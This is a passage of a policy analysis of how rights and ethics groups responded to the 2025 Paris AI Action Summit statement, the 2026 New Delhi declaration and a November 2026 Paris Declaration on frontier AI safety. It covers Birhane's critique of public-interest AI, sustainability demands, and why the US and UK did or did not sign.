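Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that the public needs a public version of AI. Birhane spoke on the summit's public-interest panel and thought the summit had made progress by including a wider range of people and topics. But in *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane objected to the summit's silence on corporate power, state surveillance and military AI.

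Birhane's argument begins with the habit of discussing AI as a balance of opportunities and risks. This framing treats people who build AI as creating the opportunities and people who examine its harms as slowing them down. Birhane thinks it assumes that AI is good in itself and that wide adoption will benefit the public. Public-interest projects that share these assumptions tend to take one of three overlapping forms.

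Some projects give universities and charities the resources to build their own AI. Birhane gives the example of training large language models for European languages, which often copies what the industry already does. Other projects apply "AI for good" to social problems such as the UN's development goals. Many of those problems need political will and structural change, and adding AI can create an illusion of progress while their causes remain.

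The remaining projects try to make existing systems fairer, often with better data. Birhane accepts that better data can improve a model. But a more accurate model may just be better at surveillance, and a company that gets good, representative health data may make a lot of money from it without helping patients. Correcting a model's visible bias can also hide subtler stereotypes, and it reveals little about the model's effects once people use it.

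All three approaches try to solve problems caused by technology with more technology. Birhane accepts that some of these projects may help, but doubts that they will change much for the public. The essay also points out that groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, Access Now and AI Now do not call for more AI to fix the problems of AI in their mission statements.

That last piece of evidence is weak. All three backed Current AI or the wider French effort, at least conditionally, so they evidently do not think building public AI conflicts with their missions. The AI Now Institute has some sympathy with Birhane's position, though. Its *Roadmap for Action* calls for "public-centered innovation without AI at the center", along with more worker organising.

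Birhane's own proposals are mainly about giving people power over AI that already exists. They include:

- independent audits, with the results in public databases where regulators, journalists and others can use them
- public records of the AI that governments buy and use, and of companies' energy use, military contracts and lobbying
- investigative journalism, and training for the reporters who do it
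- tools of resistance such as Glaze, which artists use to disguise their style from image generators
- unions, including those of African data workers, and worker-owned cooperatives
- legal action against harmful uses

Birhane also recommends some technology, including Māori language tools and other local projects that follow the principle of "nothing about us without us", and suggests treating data and technology as public commons. These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that AI is "inherently conservative, exploitative" even in the hands of civil society. The examples suggest a more useful test, which is whether the people affected control the system and can refuse it. Current AI's projects differ a good deal by that test.

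| Project | How it fits Birhane's argument |
|---|---|
| Alpha Chat | A public version of a commercial product, the first form Birhane criticises |
| Suno Sutra | Also more AI, though people can use it without depending on a cloud company |
| African language datasets | Better data, which may help speakers, large companies or both |
| Amazon data tools | Close to the local projects Birhane recommends, if communities really control the data |
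| Audit tools | One of Birhane's own proposals, if someone acts on the results |

Current AI is more aware of these dangers than its launch material suggested. Bdeir criticises companies that build models in many languages "regardless of consent or context", and notes that missionary translations of the Bible become training data for some Indigenous languages before their speakers have agreed. In its launch release, Current AI had promised wider access to healthcare data, which is close to Birhane's example of what could go wrong.

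Alpha Chat also complicates the objection. Birhane complains that most AI falls short of basic scientific standards because outsiders cannot inspect it. The makers of Apertus have published its data, training pipeline and methods, so researchers can study it in ways they cannot study most commercial models. Here, building more AI produced some of the transparency Birhane wants. Current AI has shown much less interest in unions, legal action or helping people refuse AI, and a foundation that hopes to give everyone an AI system is unlikely to put those first.

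### Sustainability without obligations

On the environment, civil society arrived in Paris with a clearer programme than the governments had. More than 100 organisations, AlgorithmWatch among them, supported a joint statement called *Within Bounds*, which made five demands:

- AI infrastructure that does not run on fossil fuels
- computing that stays within the planet's limits
- responsible supply chains
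- a fair say for the public in decisions about AI infrastructure
- transparency about its environmental costs

The second demand is the hardest for the industry, because it could mean building less. A data centre running entirely on nuclear or renewable power might meet the first demand and still use too much water, land or metal. By Müller and Spielkamp's account, however, the summit's prevailing message was that countries need bigger AI and lighter regulation, and need not worry too much about sustainability because "clean" nuclear energy would supply the power. Macron summed up the attitude as "plug, baby, plug".

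France launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and ITU. Its first members included 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 technology companies. Müller and Spielkamp found no enforceable obligations in the founding document, only repeated emphasis that everything in it was non-binding. They called the coalition window-dressing and said AlgorithmWatch would stay out, at least until there was proof that the coalition deserved its name. Access Now also considered it weak from the start.

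A voluntary group can still be useful. If companies agree on how to measure a model's energy use, for instance, a regulator can more easily set a limit later. But the coalition's terms give members no reason to accept such a limit, and some members profit from the growth that *Within Bounds* calls for restraining. Kak and Myers West made the related complaint that people across the summit too often took sustainability to mean using AI to help the environment, and paid too little attention to the strain that AI itself causes.

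The International Energy Agency's observatory, whose results Jessica Galissaire had looked forward to, had a narrower task and has produced more. The agency launched it in April 2025 alongside a report, *Energy and AI*. *Energy and AI* projected that the electricity use of the world's data centres would more than double between 2024 and 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours. The observatory tracks both AI's demand for electricity and energy companies' use of AI, so it covers both meanings of sustainability that Kak and Myers West distinguished.

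Global estimates of this kind help governments plan power supplies and make it harder to dismiss AI's energy use as a minor concern. They are less useful to a town deciding whether to accept a data centre, because the town needs to know how much water and electricity that data centre will use. Birhane's proposed databases would cover individual operators, including their water consumption, carbon emissions, and energy use for training and for running models. Companies hold most of those figures, and neither the Paris statement nor the coalition obliges them to publish any.

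## Did it matter that the United States did not sign?

The American refusal dominated news coverage of the summit, but most rights and ethics groups gave it little attention. Few had expected the Trump administration to sign, and some thought its priorities had prevailed in Paris anyway. The United States did sign a summit declaration in New Delhi a year later, and that text did not mention human rights.

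### What the two governments said

The United States gave no formal reason for refusing. The closest thing to one was Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris on the day other governments endorsed the statement. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports that he warned that excessive regulation could kill AI and promised to cut red tape. CSIS adds that he singled out two EU laws: the Digital Services Act, which he accused of pushing American companies into censorship, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers privacy. He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Paris statement does not regulate anyone, so none of these objections applies to it.

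Press reports offered an explanation for the American refusal that fits the statement's text better. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions American concerns about the words "sustainable and inclusive AI". CSIS heard that the Americans also disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and environmental challenges. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, a source close to the organisers had expected the refusal.

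The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports Britain's reasons for not signing. A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and the government noted that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

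Ministers kept to this account for months. In March, Feryal Clark told Parliament that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Another minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same explanation in a letter in July. The negotiators had evidently failed to get what they wanted, since a British government source cited by PYMNTS complained of specific language that Britain could not amend.

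### Little surprise about Washington, more about London

TEDIC found the American position unsurprising because the Trump administration had dropped inclusive and sustainable AI from its priorities. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, agreed and told Computer Weekly that the administration's "version of free speech blacklists these terms". She also called Vance's speech confused because he promised deregulation while championing new competitors and a voice for workers, both of which she thought need regulation.

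British groups were more troubled by their own government's failure to sign. In Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity, warned that Britain risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility as a world leader" on safe and ethical AI. His main concern was misinformation, and he wanted ministers to stop leaving technology companies to decide how to define and label misleading AI-generated content. The summit statement contains no concrete measures on misinformation, so signing it would not have changed this, and the loss he described was mostly to Britain's reputation.

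Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". But the UK government was complaining about what the statement left out, and Birtwistle's own director thought the text too weak. National security is a real omission, because even a text limited to civil uses could have mentioned cyberattacks, which criminals can carry out with a civilian AI system.

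Several people suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington. Tennison raised the possibility, and Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance told New America that Britain probably feared losing American engagement with its AI institutes. Neither offered evidence. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer's *Leaked* that Britain should strongly consider declining if the Americans did. But Bradley also complained that the draft contained nothing concrete on research or government testing, which could be a reason to refuse regardless of Washington's position.

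Lalani took the small number of refusals as a sign that most of the world understands the dangers AI poses to public institutions and human rights. Several close American allies signed, including Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, so the refusal did not start a wider retreat. But the statement imposes so few obligations that it is easy to sign, and concern for human rights is probably not why China signed it.

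Mike Bracken, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, thought the refusals should not overshadow what the summit had set up. He told Computer Weekly that the events that matter produce "institutions, money, change and delivery", and gave Current AI and the sustainability coalition as examples. Current AI partly supports his view, since American foundations, Google and Salesforce became core partners despite the American government's absence. Market power is harder to address without American cooperation, because many of the dominant companies are American and other governments will have more difficulty regulating them if Washington treats regulation as an attack.

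### Influence without a signature

AlgorithmWatch's directors, Müller and Spielkamp, thought Europe was choosing to adopt the American approach. They summed up Europe's attitude as "We need to copy-paste the US", and noted that Vance said he liked the summit's "deregulatory flavor". TEDIC also saw Trump's influence throughout the agenda. It complained that speakers presented the EU's AI Act as a burden, and that the EU announced 200 billion euros for AI infrastructure. TEDIC describes this as public money, but CSIS says 150 billion of it came from a private initiative.

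Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), two Canadian academics who belonged to the summit's public-interest working group, made a similar argument in *The Paris AI Summit*, an op-ed for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They called deregulation the summit's underlying message and cited the EU's withdrawal of its AI liability directive as evidence. Unlike Bracken, they thought the refusals to sign were themselves a setback for global governance. They doubted that countries could compensate by building "sovereign AI", since Canada, for example, runs its technology on American systems.

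European leaders clearly talked more about investment and less about rules, but it is less clear that they got this from Washington. France had its own reasons to sound friendly to business, since it wanted investors and announced commitments of more than 109 billion euros. Macron also defended regulation at the summit, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward". The groups have better evidence that the two sides had moved closer together than that one copied the other.

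Access Now blamed geopolitics for the text's lack of tangible action but did not say which governments were responsible, or how. If it meant the United States, the organisers gave up substance for a US signature they did not get.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, argued nearly the opposite. He told Davies that the text lacked substance and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". The explanation suited him, because his institute had urged countries not to sign. It fits what Britain said but not Vance's speech, since a government that wanted to put growth before safety would probably have liked a stronger text even less.

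### Did France soften the text for Washington?

Three versions of the statement make it possible to test part of Access Now's claim. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January 2025, the Council of the EU circulated a near-final version on 7 February, and the Prime Minister of Canada's website has the final text. Line by line, they are almost the same document. The six priorities, the three measures to deliver them and the paragraph on safety have the same wording in all three. Apart from formatting and trivial corrections, there are three differences:

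- The number of countries attending is "XX" in both drafts and "over 100" in the final text.
- The footnote limiting the statement to civil uses is in the Council's version, but not in the draft as Transformer printed it.
- The sentence about other governance forums changed, and then changed back.

The Council's version had a line about mapping AI governance that the final statement lacks. The January draft already had the weaker wording, so the omission does not appear to be a late retreat. The Europeans may have asked for something firmer and failed to get it, or the Council may have been working from a different draft.

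There is no sign that anyone diluted the statement in its last 12 days to win over Washington. The terms the Americans reportedly objected to were the obvious ones to cut, but all of them survived. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" stayed in the title, and the text still praised the "diversity of the AI ecosystem", acknowledged multilateral initiatives and discussed AI's energy use. France had been warned, since Transformer had pointed to this language before the summit as a reason the Trump administration might refuse to sign. If Britain was still trying to amend the text after 30 January, it had no visible success.

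The statement could still have been softened before the leaked draft. Trump won the election in November 2024 and took office ten days before the date on that draft. French officials could have removed firmer commitments in those months because they expected American, Chinese or Indian objections. Only earlier drafts could show whether they did.

### The declaration Washington did sign

The New Delhi summit produced a declaration that the United States, Britain and China all endorsed. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs contains 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency, slightly more than the 88 or 89 in other accounts. It also includes Russia, Iran and Cuba. Seven countries that signed the Paris statement, including Nigeria and South Africa, are not on it.

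The New Delhi Declaration's signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" a charter, platform or set of principles on each of seven themes, from access to computing resources to energy efficiency. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The terms "human rights", "safety", "inclusive", "sustainable", "diversity" and "multilateral" do not appear. The nearest thing to environmental concern is a line recognizing AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions, but the official text mentions neither.

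The omissions closely match what the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris, but that doesn't prove India made them to secure an American signature. India had accepted the Paris statement's references to human rights, but as host it may have preferred to leave them out. The US government still opposed global governance. In New Delhi, the White House's Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

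Britain signed the declaration even though it is no clearer on global governance than the Paris statement and offers little on security beyond recognizing its importance. This also casts doubt on Britain's explanation for refusing to sign in Paris.

Rights groups had little chance to change the wording at the AI Impact Summit. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated six days before the summit opened, is nearly identical to the final text. Derechos Digitales' *AI Impact Summit* (2026) criticises the declaration for omitting human rights and for promoting efficient AI systems while ignoring the social and environmental effects of data centres. But the group, which took part in the discussions, saw two gains in a text that both China and the United States had signed. It read the references to international processes as support for the UN's work on limits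 to AI, and it thought the text's respect for national sovereignty left countries room to make their own rules.

The first gain is slight because the New Delhi signatories refer to "existing international and other initiatives" without naming the UN, whereas the Paris signatories named its planned dialogue and its scientific panel. Sovereignty is more useful because a government that wants to regulate AI can cite it. But Kratsios also spoke of "AI sovereignty", by which he meant owning and using the best technology available, preferably American. Derechos Digitales itself noted that countries contradict themselves when they invoke sovereignty while adopting tools that foreign companies control.

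Other groups were harsher. Amnesty International concluded that the summits had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, as saying the summit "promises little more than spectacle". It also cites a coalition of digital rights groups that found the organisers had not meaningfully taken up grassroots proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight. The Institute for Human Rights and Business objected in *India AI Summit* that the agenda did not examine AI as "a system of power". Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, was more hopeful, though about the countries and communities he met that wanted to build open-source AI rather than about the declaration.

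### A firmer text without Washington

On 9 November 2026, France hosted the signing of a very different document, the Paris Declaration, which deals with the most advanced AI models. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls it the Paris Call. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

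The commitments are voluntary but more specific than anything in the earlier two texts. All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format, so that people can compare them. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But the signatories mostly just "recognize the value" of better sharing of information about serious incidents. They set no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks a means of enforcement.

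Rights and ethics groups do not appear to have published verdicts on this declaration yet, but it meets some of their earlier demands. It has the beginnings of the accountability tools that Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute found lacking in the Paris statement, and comparable evaluation results would help outsiders produce the report card that participants in the 2024 consultation wanted. Governments also recognise that the law must clarify who is responsible for "large-scale damages". That may not help someone wrongly denied benefits by an automated system, the kind of case Amnesty has documented in India. The declaration does not mention human rights, discrimination or AI's environmental harms. The signatories credit the Seoul summit's safety commitments as groundwork, but not the AI Action Summit that France itself hosted.

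| | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 58 | 90 | 9 |
| United States | No | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human rights | In two places | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Firmest commitment | Launch of a public-interest AI platform | Continued cooperation | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels |

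Britain's record fits more than one explanation. It has signed one text with the United States and another without it, so it does not always follow the American position. The text it signed without the United States was about security, the subject it had found missing in Paris.

Of the three texts, the United States signed the one that asks least of its signatories. It is not against all joint declarations. A week after the November meeting in Paris, it signed one with nine partners on protecting sensitive AI technology, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Getting an American signature on a broad summit text may therefore mean giving up most of the language rights groups care about. But three texts by different hosts are weak evidence. The November declaration from Paris also omits human rights, and the United States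 still did not sign it, so Washington cannot be the only obstacle to including that language.

An American signature also has only modest value while the texts are non-binding. Endorsing the Paris statement would have given campaigners something to quote, but no new way to enforce anyone's rights. American companies can make voluntary promises without their government's signature, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in November. Groups that want binding rules need other governments to pass them and apply them to American companies. Vance's warning against "tightening the screws" was therefore a bigger problem for these groups than his government's refusal to sign.
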